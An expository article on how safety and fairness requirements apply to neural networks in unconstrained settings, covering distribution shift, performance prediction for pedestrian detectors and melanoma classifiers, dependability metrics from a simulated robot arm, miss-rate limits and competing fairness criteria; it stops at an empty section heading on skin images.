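# Safety and fairness requirements for neural networks in unconstrained environments, and the role of performance prediction

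## How a network's performance changes when it leaves its test conditions

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, often millions of them, by adjusting them until the network's answers fit a large collection of examples. Neural networks are used to find pedestrians in images from a car's camera and to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Errors in either task can injure or kill people, so engineers and regulators set safety requirements, which limit how often the system may cause harm, and fairness requirements, which limit how unevenly its errors may fall on different groups of people. These requirements apply to the network in use, but the developer measures its performance beforehand,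 on test examples that may not resemble the streets or patients it will be used on. Performance prediction attempts to estimate how often a finished network will err in a new setting before anyone has collected correct answers there.

### How developers measure a network

An example's label is its correct answer, such as "melanoma" or "benign" for a skin lesion, or the position of each person in a street scene. Developers split their labelled examples into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they use to measure its performance on examples it was not trained on. The error rate is the share of test examples the network gets wrong.

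A single error rate combines missed cancers with false alarms, so evaluations of yes-or-no decisions usually give two figures. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the network finds. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly identifies as harmless. Most networks produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be to count as a yes. Lowering this threshold raises recall but reduces specificity. AUC, the "area under the curve" that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold, does not depend on which threshold the developer chooses. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

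The right performance metric depends on which errors cause the most harm. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff et al., 2021) measures a pedestrian detector by recall alone, because missing a pedestrian is a greater safety risk than avoiding one who isn't there.

### Operating domain and context

The operating domain is the mix of conditions and people that a network meets in use. Carmakers also work with an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer declares that a system is designed to work, such as motorways in dry daylight. Use may go beyond the ODD, because drivers can switch on some commercial systems in any conditions, as O'Brien and colleagues observe. An unconstrained environment is one whose conditions the developer cannot fix or list completely in advance, such as a public road or a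 phone app that accepts skin photographs from anyone.

Context means any describable condition of an input other than its correct label, such as darkness, weather, or the make of a scanner. Context is useful because people often know how common a condition is in a place from which they have no labelled images. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of a pedestrian detector that its developers test in Palo Alto and plan to use in Seattle. Weather patterns and population statistics indicate how common different contexts will be in Seattle before anyone has recorded images there.

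An invented example shows how much the mix can matter. A pedestrian detector misses 5% of people by day and 25% at night. In its test set, 80% of the people appear by day, so the overall share missed is

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 4% + 5% = 9%.

The developer then takes it to a city where only 40% of the people it meets appear by day:

0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 25% = 2% + 15% = 17%.

If the requirement is to miss no more than 10%, the detector meets it in the test but fails it in the city, although the network is unchanged. The miss rate exceeds 10% once more than a quarter of encounters happen at night, and in the test set a fifth did. The calculation also assumes that the miss rates of 5% by day and 25% at night stay the same in the new city. Worse street lighting there would raise the night rate.

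Real detectors vary at least as much. The one that O'Brien and colleagues tested had a recall between 47% and 87%, depending on the time of day, the size of the crowd and whether the person stood in the road. Of the context features they examined, image brightness was the most informative about whether the detector would miss someone. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m, the most accurate in clear weather, found 55% of the people in clear daytime images and 36% at night. The clear images came from a different collection than the others, so darkness may not account for the whole drop. Within the second collection, though, its recall was also lower at night (36%) than in snow (47%).

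### Kinds of distribution shift

A difference between the data on which developers tested a network and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Write x for the input and y for the correct label. The probability p(x, y) describes how often each pairing of input and label occurs, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In the invented city, for example, more of the images are dark, but the correct label for a person in a dark image is still "person."

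In label shift, the frequency of the classes, p(y), changes while the images within each class look the same as before. The two melanoma collections O'Brien used differ greatly in this frequency. Melanoma appears in 1,113 of 10,015 images (11%) in HAM10000 and in 584 of 33,126 (under 2%) in SIIM-ISIC. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of melanomas and clears 80% of benign lesions in both. In 1,000 images with the HAM10000 mix, it flags 89 of about 111 melanomas along with 178 benign lesions, so one alarm in three is correct. In 1,000 images with the SIIM-ISIC mix, it flags 14 of about 18 melanomas along with 196 benign lesions, so one alarm in fifteen is correct. Recall, specificity and AUC stay the same because none of them depends on how common the classes are, but a doctor deciding which alarms to act on would notice a large difference.

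Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between the input and the correct answer. Suppose dermatologists revised the criteria for melanoma and reclassified some benign lesions as malignant. The photographs and the network's answers would stay the same, but some of those answers would now be wrong. No one can detect such a change from unlabelled photographs, so performance predictions made from them cannot account for it.

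Moving a network usually changes several of these things at once. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports that a skin-lesion classifier's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 74.3% to 54.9% when the classifier moved from specialist skin images to smartphone photographs. The mix of diagnoses also changed, so the study does not attribute the drop to the camera alone. O'Brien notes that developers routinely compensate for changes in class frequency, for instance by sampling the classes equally during training. Changes in context are harder to correct, particularly when nobody knows which context matters.

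### The melanoma classifier that depended on saturation

In one example from the thesis, O'Brien trained VGG, an older network design, to tell melanoma from benign lesions on 3,137 HAM10000 images and tested it on another 4,544. HAM10000 often has several images of the same lesion, so O'Brien put all images of a lesion in the same set to keep near-copies of training images out of the test. O'Brien sampled melanoma and benign images in equal numbers during training. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.852 on the test images.

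The same classifier had an AUC of 0.599 on SIIM-ISIC, which six centres gathered over 22 years. It ranked a melanoma above a benign lesion about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. AUC does not depend on class proportions, so the rarity of melanoma in SIIM-ISIC cannot explain the lower score. The images within the classes must have differed in some way that affected the classifier's ranking.

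To find out what the network's performance depended on, O'Brien ranked six context features by how much information each gave about whether its answers were correct. Image saturation, the vividness of the colours, came first, ahead of the patient's sex and age, the site of the lesion, and the brightness and hue of the image. Saturation has no clinical meaning, although sex and age are related to the risk of melanoma. In the training images, however, every melanoma had a saturation of 38% or less, while benign lesions ranged up to 70%, so the most vivid images were all benign. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the collection that has nothing to do with the disease. Because the test images came from the same collection, testing on them could not reveal the problem. The classifier's AUC on the test images was 0.852 overall, but it was 0.93 or more on images with a saturation of at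 least 25% and 0.74 or less on the paler ones, which included most of the melanomas.

O'Brien concluded that the classifier relied chiefly on saturation. The evidence for this is correlational, because the experiment did not alter any image's saturation to see whether the classifier's answer changed, and the two collections also differ in other ways. It is still good evidence that the test score was a poor guide to performance on new images, and the ranking indicated this without any labels from SIIM-ISIC. Other incidental features of images have had similar effects. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, recount how surgical markings on the skin cut a certified network's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%.

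Newer networks have the same problem. Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, trained six networks of different designs on HAM10000 and tested them on 15,172 images from a hospital in Barcelona. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, fell from 0.664–0.700 on HAM10000 to 0.401–0.476 in Barcelona. The different class mix in Barcelona, which Pınar and colleagues point to, cannot fully explain the drop, because balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight and a change in class frequencies alone would leave it roughly the same. The network that ranked first on HAM10000 came second in Barcelona, behind one that had ranked fourth. AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, so the networks still ranked cases fairly well and went wrong mainly in turning scores into decisions. Those decisions are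 what matter to patients. The network in *NeuroPlast*, tested on the same two collections, found 45.2% of melanomas in HAM10000 and 18.6% in the Barcelona images.

Foundation models, which learn from large and varied image collections before being adapted to a task, do somewhat better. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with a network trained on skin cancer, moving each from cancer images to photographs of mostly non-cancerous skin conditions. It kept the networks fixed and fitted only a simple final classifier for each task. The cancer network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.21, when guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14. The balanced accuracy of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model with no training in dermatology, fell from 0.47 to 0.31. The two tasks used different sets of labels, so part of each drop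 may be because the new categories were harder to tell apart.

### The claim that prediction is essential

None of these falls could be predicted from the original test score. According to *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026), the performance of foundation models on chest X-rays also varies widely between hospitals, and nobody can know it in advance without labels from the new hospital. In 2021, O'Brien and colleagues proposed treating the prediction of such changes as a separate task, which they named Network Generalization Prediction (NGP). Their first method based its predictions on known conditions such as brightness.

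*Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) presents a prediction method that needs only unlabelled images. Its discussion section says that techniques able to predict performance in new operating domains without labelled data are "essential for both the safety and the fairness" of deep neural networks, a claim O'Brien repeated in the thesis. On safety, the paper argues that developers need to know how a network will perform in a new domain before it causes harm there. On fairness, O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that pedestrian detectors and melanoma classifiers can do worse for people with darker skin, and they suggest that their method could recognise when images of under-represented groups fall outside what the test covered. They also say that they do not address fairness in AI directly, and their experiments do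 not compare groups of people. Taken literally, "essential" means that a developer cannot meet either requirement without such predictions.

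## What a safety requirement asks of a neural network

Engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) trace the terms in this definition through the standards for road vehicles in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. In these standards, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health. Some other safety standards also count damage to property as harm, but these do not.

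A requirement to avoid "unreasonable" risk allows some risk to remain, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers derive a criterion from a benchmark, such as accident statistics for the market where they will sell the car or the limits already accepted for comparable systems. Civil aviation sets a fixed limit for the worst class of failure, which must occur less than once in a billion hours.

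Safety overlaps with accuracy, reliability and robustness but differs from each. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and it counts every error equally. Reliability is the chance that a system keeps working, so every breakdown lowers it, even a harmless one such as a car failing to start. Robustness, in machine learning, means that performance stays stable when conditions change or the input is noisy. A pedestrian detector that misses a third of people in every kind of weather is robust to changes in weather, but it is not safe to use for braking a car.

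Safety is also a property of a whole system in a particular environment. The same detector might be safe enough on a warehouse cart that moves at walking pace and can stop within a few centimetres, but far too dangerous in a car on a motorway.

### Why the usual software checks do not carry over

Long before neural networks, engineers had methods for showing that software was safe enough to control a chemical plant or a car's brakes. This work is called functional safety. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) explains that IEC 61508 is the general standard for it and that ISO 26262 adapts that standard for road vehicles. Engineers write down what the software must do and link each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They run white-box tests, which they design by looking at the code, and colleagues read the code for mistakes. O'Brien argues that all these techniques are difficult or impossible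 to apply directly to neural networks.

A programmer can implement "brake fully if the radar reports an obstacle within ten metres," and a reviewer can find the lines that do it. No one can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply labelled examples instead. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that these examples are necessarily incomplete, so it is unclear how anyone could show that the network handles every hazard. They also suggest that pedestrian recognition may be impossible to specify in principle, and that this is why developers need machine learning for it. Engineers can still write partial requirements, such as which conditions the training images must cover, or that the system must reject any detected "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

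White-box testing loses most of its value for neural networks. In an ordinary program, each branch handles a certain class of cases, so testers choose inputs that together run every branch. A typical image network has almost no branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions on every photograph, so a single test image can run every line of code without showing whether the network will handle the next image correctly. The network's internal units switch on and off, but in far more combinations than anyone could test.

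Code review works least well for neural networks. The methods that ISO 26262 lists for checking a software unit include walk-throughs, inspection and static analysis (*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, 2018). One of their purposes is to show that the source code matches its design. A reviewer can spot a missing case or a wrong sign in a program, but a single network weight is neither right nor wrong by itself because its effect depends on millions of others. Retraining on slightly different data can also change the weights completely, so even a successful review would not carry over to the next version.

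Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 listed for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to machine learning at all, including a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. Others worked unchanged, such as fault injection, which for a network can mean breaking connections or altering weights at random. The old checks still apply to the conventional code around the network, including the software that decides when to brake. Newer standards address machine learning directly, but people still cannot interpret a network by reading its weights.

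The remaining evidence about the network itself is mostly statistical. Engineers have to assume that the network will sometimes fail and estimate how often. A proof that a program never divides by zero holds wherever the program runs, but a miss rate measured in Palo Alto may not hold in Seattle.

### Separating harmful failures from the rest

A safety requirement needs more than an error rate, because an error rate does not distinguish failures that hurt someone from failures that only leave a task undone. O'Brien therefore sorts each test outcome into one of three classes. A success completes the task without harm, a task failure leaves the task undone but harms no one, and a harmful failure causes harm, whether or not the network completes the task.

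To estimate how common each outcome will be in a new operating domain, O'Brien divides the possible conditions into cells, numbered m = 1 to M. Let p(m) be the probability that the operating domain presents conditions in cell m. Let s(m), t(m) and h(m) be the shares of tests in that cell that ended in success, task failure and harmful failure. Then

ML Dependability: D = Σ p(m) s(m)

Task Undependability: T = Σ p(m) t(m)

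Harmful Undependability: H = Σ p(m) h(m)

where each sum runs over all M cells. Every test has exactly one of the three outcomes, so D + T + H = 1. The calculation is the one that took the invented pedestrian detector from a 9% miss rate to 17% when it met more people at night. A safety requirement sets a ceiling on H in the operating domain, and D can be high while H is still unacceptable.

### The robot-arm experiment

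O'Brien tested these quantities on a simulated robot arm that moves along a line 50 inches long. An obstacle crosses the line from right to left at constant speed, with its lower edge 25 inches from the robot's base. The robot has 100 seconds to reach or pass a goal position without touching the obstacle. Scenarios differ only in the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), its start time (0 to 10 seconds) and the goal position (0 to 50 inches). Missing the goal is a task failure, and a collision is a harmful failure.

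A small network chose every second whether to move the arm five inches forward or back. It received the positions of the arm and the obstacle, the obstacle's speed and the goal, with some noise added to imitate real sensors. It did not receive the time. O'Brien trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reaching the goal earned 30 points and a collision lost 50, a choice meant to put safety ahead of finishing the task.

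The network succeeded in 90.35% of 100,000 test scenarios spread evenly over the possible speeds, start times and goals. Another 4.18% ended in task failure and 5.47% in collision. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass, so it ran out of time, but only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less. Collisions happened only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. The heavier penalty had not taught the network to put safety first, since in most of the scenarios that ended in a collision it had time to wait and still reach the goal.

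O'Brien then divided each of the three dimensions into ten equal parts, which gave 1,000 cells with about 100 tests in each, and predicted D, T and H for four new sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evenly spread, 0 to 10 | Evenly spread, 0 to 30 |
| 2 | Evenly spread, 0 to 10 | Evenly spread, 30 to 50 |
| 3 | Normal distribution, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Evenly spread, 30 to 50 |
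| 4 | Normal distribution, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Normal distribution, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

The test results indicate what the method would predict for the first two sets. No collision in the test had a goal below 38.47 inches, so the predicted H for the first set is zero. The goals in the second set come from the most distant 40% of the range, which contained all the collisions, so the predicted H is about 5.47% ÷ 0.40 = 13.7%. Someone who relied on the overall test result would have expected 5.47% for both sets.

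To check the predictions, O'Brien ran 100,000 simulations under each set of conditions. All twelve predictions, three for each set, came within two percentage points of the observed result. They were less accurate for the normal distributions, probably in part because using a cell's average means assuming that scenarios are spread within the cell as they were in the test. In the test, the slowest cells covered speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the third and fourth sets, about 7% of the obstacles did not move, because O'Brien set any negative speed drawn from the normal distribution to zero. O'Brien expects smaller cells to improve the predictions.

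The simulation was an easy case for prediction because three known numbers described everything that affected the outcome except sensor noise, O'Brien knew exactly how common each value would be, and every cell contained tests. None of this holds for a camera on a public road, where two images from the same weather and light can have different outcomes.

The experiment also showed that engineers can make a network safer without retraining it, by adding an external protection called a safety function. A relief valve in a chemical plant is one example. It opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the rest of the control system is doing. O'Brien's safety function for the robot capped the goal passed to the network at 37.97 inches, half an inch short of where the collisions began. The robot still had to reach the original goal to succeed, and it could do so because it kept moving after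 it passed the capped one.

In 100,000 new scenarios from the test conditions, collisions fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, about seven in total. Task failures rose slightly, from 4.18% to 4.81%. Successes also rose, to 95.19%, because the cap made the network wait for the obstacle in scenarios where it had previously collided. O'Brien did not expect this gain and does not think safety functions will usually produce one. The remaining collisions occurred where both the goal and the obstacle's speed were at the top of their ranges. O'Brien tested the cap only under the original conditions, and it worked because a single number separated the dangerous scenarios from the rest. It may not be possible to separate a pedestrian detector's failures so simply.

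### From a risk target to a limit on misses

A ceiling on harm has to become a limit on the network's errors before developers can test against it. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real car. Suppose that society accepts at most 10⁻⁷ collisions with pedestrians per hour of driving, or one in ten million hours. The car has ten critical encounters an hour, in which it will hit someone unless it reacts. If the detector misses the person, other safeguards, such as a radar or an attentive driver, prevent the collision 99.9% of the time. Then

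collisions per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate × share of misses that the safeguards do not catch

10⁻⁷ = 10 × miss rate × 0.001

miss rate = 10⁻⁵.

The detector may miss one person in 100,000 critical encounters. This is a far finer scale than the two-percentage-point errors of the robot-arm predictions.

The target in this example is strict by human standards. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates from German accident statistics that human drivers on motorways go about 130,000 hours between accidents with severe or fatal injuries, and proposes that automated cars should do 10 to 100 times better. It derives a limit for missed vehicles in much the same way. It calculates from drone recordings of German motorways that a car spends about 20% of its time in situations where failing to detect the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. For one severe collision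 in ten million hours, it allows 5 × 10⁻⁷ severe misses an hour, of which a fifth, or 10⁻⁷, would fall in dangerous situations. The illustrative car may have 10⁻⁴ misses an hour in such situations, a thousand times as many. The whole difference comes from the 99.9% credited to the other safeguards, so the developer needs evidence for that figure as much as for the detector.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards work as well after a miss as at any other time. Darkness or heavy rain can defeat a camera, a laser scanner and a driver together. Suppose that half of the detector's misses happen in conditions where the safeguards catch only 90%. The share that gets through is then

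0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0505,

and the collision rate is about 50 times the target, although the detector still meets its limit of 10⁻⁵.

Putze and colleagues find similar weaknesses in a worked example in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction. The example multiplies a rate of hazardous behaviour by a chain of probabilities, but omits some of the conditions on which each probability depends. It also treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they partly depend on the car itself. A car that uses motorways more often will meet more lorries. Finally, the example considers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury. If missed pedestrians were one of ten equally important causes of collisions in the illustrative car, they could account for only a tenth of the acceptable risk, and the limit would be 10⁻⁶.

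### When misses come in runs

An encounter lasts several seconds, during which a detector processes many images, or frames. Missing a person in one frame rarely matters if the detector finds them in the next. The limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to whole encounters, but developers usually measure misses per frame. Converting between the two rates requires an assumption about how misses cluster.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) examines a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car's laser-based detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames a second. A tracking program remembers vehicles that the detector has already found and drops them only after nine consecutive misses. If the car then goes about five more frames without braking, a collision becomes unavoidable. A collision therefore requires the detector to miss the vehicle in at least 14 of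 the 55 frames in the longest approach.

In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames, which Salay and colleagues raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If each frame is an independent draw, the probability of at least 14 misses is

Σ C(55, k) × 0.067ᵏ × 0.933⁵⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. A detector that misses one frame in fifteen thus comes close to a limit of one encounter in 100,000.

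At the other extreme, a detector that misses a vehicle once might miss it in every frame. The probability of a dangerous run is then 6.7%, about 5,800 times higher, with the same per-frame miss rate. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, and a little correlation is enough to push the failure rate over the limit. If one vehicle in 1,000 has an unusual shape that the detector never recognises, the per-frame miss rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the detector fails in at least one encounter in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit.

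Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They consider independence reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, and suggest calculating the two separately. Independence also depends on what causes the misses. Errors from falling rain may vary from frame to frame, but a surface that reflects the laser poorly will make misses more likely throughout the approach.

The estimated collision rate also depends on how a run of misses is counted. Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. They treated every frame as a new situation and estimated one severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting three events instead would give one about every 2.3 hours. Both figures are far below the 130,000 hours for human drivers, but this was an academic detector working alone, and the calculation assumed that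 every vehicle ahead was standing still.

Correlation also reduces the amount of evidence in a test. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 10⁻⁵, a developer needs about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss (−ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁵). A thousand frames of the same pedestrian do not count as a thousand encounters. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) reports this problem for a different requirement, a limit on the share of a detector's reported cars that are wrong. When Patel and Jung counted each recording in two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, as one independent unit, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met any of their target limits.

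The results also show the danger of limiting only one kind of error. The detector could discard low-confidence detections, but after conditions changed, the settings that kept wrong detections within the limit also discarded most of the correct ones, leaving the driving software without information about those real cars.

### Two detectors with the same recall

O'Brien and colleagues chose recall as a metric for its relevance to safety, but recall does not show which people a detector misses. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, 200 in the road and 800 on the pavement. Detectors A and B each find 900 of them, so both have a recall of 90%. A misses 10% of the people in each place, 20 in the road and 80 on the pavement. All 100 people B misses are in the road, so it misses half of the people the car is most likely to hit.

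O'Brien's three quantities do distinguish A from B. If missing a person in the road counts as a harmful failure and missing a person on the pavement counts as a task failure, A has D = 90%, T = 8% and H = 2%, while B has D = 90%, T = 0 and H = 10%. The difference grows in a city where 40% of people are in the road. There, A's recall stays at 90% and its H rises to 4%, while B's recall falls to 80% and its H rises to 20%. In the pedestrian experiments, O'Brien accounted for this distinction by reporting recall separately for people in the road and people outside it.

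Standing in the road is only a rough sign of danger, though. A child about to step off the pavement may be in more danger than an adult crossing 100 metres ahead. Oboril and colleagues call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes what the car's planning software decides to do in an emergency. Salay and colleagues likewise count only misses that could contribute to a specified hazard, such as failing to brake for a stopped car. These definitions are closer to actual risk, but they depend on the car's speed, brakes and software as well as the detector. A developer who puts the same detector in a faster car must therefore reassess which misses are harmful.

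H also leaves out severity, which is one of the two parts of the definition of risk. It gives a bruise and a death the same weight, so a developer who uses it in a safety requirement needs to set a separate upper limit on it for each level of injury, as Salay and colleagues propose for their own method.

A low average also doesn't guarantee that the risk is reasonable for everyone. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires both that the overall risk be below the accepted level and that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A detector could have a low H across a city and still fail the second requirement if most of the people it fails to detect in the road are children or wheelchair users.

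## What a fairness requirement asks of a neural network

A developer has to measure a detector's errors on children and wheelchair users separately to find out whether it puts either group at unreasonable risk. Fairness requirements also start from errors measured separately for each subgroup, which is a set of people who share an attribute such as age, sex or skin tone. A performance gap is the difference in an error rate between two subgroups.

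### Four requirements that can conflict

"Fair" can mean several things even after everyone has agreed on the error rate and the subgroups. Let e(g) be the error rate for subgroup g, such as the share of its members that a pedestrian detector misses. A requirement could then take any of these forms:

- Equal error rates: e(g) is the same for every subgroup.
- A limit on the gap: the highest e(g) minus the lowest is at most some number d.
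- A minimum standard: e(g) is at most some number c for every subgroup.
- The best attainable result for the worst-off: of the networks available, the developer chooses the one whose highest e(g) is lowest.

Researchers call equal recall across subgroups "equal opportunity." If false alarm rates are also equal, they call it "equalised odds." Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe a separate line of work on getting the best result for the worst-off subgroup.

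Suppose a developer can choose between three detectors for a city where 90% of pedestrians are adults and 10% are children:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | All pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 1.5% |
| Q | 6% | 8% | 2 points | 6.2% |
| R | 12% | 12% | 0 | 12% |

Only R has equal error rates. Q and R meet a gap limit of three points, and P and Q meet a minimum standard of 10%. The worst-off rule selects P, which has the widest gap but misses the fewest children.

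The developer could also equalize P's miss rates by having it ignore five of every 99 adults it finds. P would then miss 6% of adults and 6% of children, which would put more adults in danger without making any child safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. Neither the minimum standard nor the worst-off rule forbids it here, because the highest miss rate is still 6%. The developer needs a further condition to rule it out, such as a limit on the overall miss rate.

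The worst-off rule is also harder to check than the others. A regulator can check a minimum standard or a gap limit by testing one detector, but has to know what other detectors could achieve to decide whether this one is the best for children.

### How fairness differs from safety

A detector can be safe on average and still be dangerous for children. Suppose it misses 1% of adults and 20% of children, and that children are 5% of the people it meets. Overall it misses

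0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1% = 1.95%,

which meets a limit of 2%. The average hides the problem because there are few children in it.

A detector can treat two groups almost equally and still be too unreliable to brake a car. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on photographs from vehicle cameras. One of them, PRNet, missed 54.4% of lighter-skinned and 54.6% of darker-skinned pedestrians during the day.

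The minimum standard is the closest of the four requirements to a safety requirement, since it applies a safety limit to each subgroup separately. The other three compare subgroups, so a network can meet any of them while harming people in every subgroup too often.

Equal miss rates do not guarantee equal risk. If children step in front of cars twice as often as adults, a detector that misses both at the same rate will contribute to twice as many collisions per child as per adult. To equalise risk, a developer would have to give the detector a lower miss rate for children than for adults.

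### Tests of pedestrian detectors

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran an early test of whether object detection differs by skin tone. They used BDD100K, a collection of American driving images, and sorted pedestrians into lighter (types 1 to 3) and darker (types 4 to 6) groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Because skin tone is hard to judge in a small image, they kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation images.

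They scored eight detectors by average precision, which combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct. When a detector's box had to overlap the true one by at least 75%, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When 50% was enough, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but outlined darker-skinned people less exactly. A poorly placed box could give a car the wrong position for a person, but that is less serious than failing to detect them.

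The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculate that each score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors showed a gap under the strict rule, but they were tested on the same 487 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate samples would be. At night, one detector did better on darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them.

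The evidence on age is stronger. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detection methods on a set of street photographs. The 24 most accurate all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. Only about 41 of the 589 labelled people (7%) were children, and Brandão did all the labelling himself. Li and colleagues later found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 20,115 age labels from four driving datasets. Their eight detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. To check whether the scarcity of children had distorted the comparison, they removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap stayed about the same.

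For skin tone, Li and colleagues found an average difference of 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. This probably doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because they counted a person as found if the boxes overlapped by more than 50%, and under a similar rule the earlier gap had almost vanished too. The two studies are also not independent. Both used BDD100K, and the later study's 3,513 skin-tone labels match the number Wilson and colleagues collected for the BDD100K training images.

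An earlier version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* reported a miss rate 7.5 points higher for darker-skinned people. Almost all of that difference came from two detectors. One of them, YOLOX, appeared to miss 38.8% of darker-skinned and 8.1% of lighter-skinned pedestrians. In the revised version, its daytime miss rates are 4.0% and 4.9%. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised the earlier finding, which is based on numbers that the researchers have since replaced.

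*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared miss rates by posture. The detectors missed people more often when they were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight arms. Someone crossing in front of a car usually appears from the side, so the side-view gap affects the people most likely to be hit. Posture could also contribute to gaps between age groups, because children run and bend down more than adults, as Brandão points out.

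Skin colour seems to affect how well face detectors work. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images by the perceived ethnicity and sex of each face and found that detectors performed notably worse for Black people. Leaving Black faces out of the training data widened the disparity more than leaving out any other group, so the mix of training images accounts for at least some of it.

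### Whether a fairer detector has to be a worse one

Several of these results suggest that developers can reduce a gap without losing accuracy, though they often assume otherwise. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight given to darker-skinned people in training, average precision under the strict rule rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. In the posture study, the detector with the lowest overall miss rate, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest gaps.

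But the answer depends partly on how one measures a gap. In daytime tests by Li and colleagues, the detector Faster RCNN missed 4.5% of adults and 25.0% of children, while MGAN missed 27.9% of adults and 43.5% of children. MGAN has the smaller gap, at 15.6 points compared with 20.5. The two detectors differ even more by ratio, since Faster RCNN missed children 5.6 times as often as adults and MGAN only 1.6 times. A rule that limited either the gap or the ratio would favour MGAN, even though it misses far more children. Brandão describes a similar choice. The most accurate method in the 2019 comparison had one of the wider gaps between children and adults, but it still found children more often than the next-best method.

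The result also depends on the confidence threshold above which a detector reports a person. In the posture study, raising this threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, from 7% to 61%. A gap measured at one threshold is weak evidence of the gap at another, so a requirement has to apply at the threshold the car will use.

### Tests on skin images

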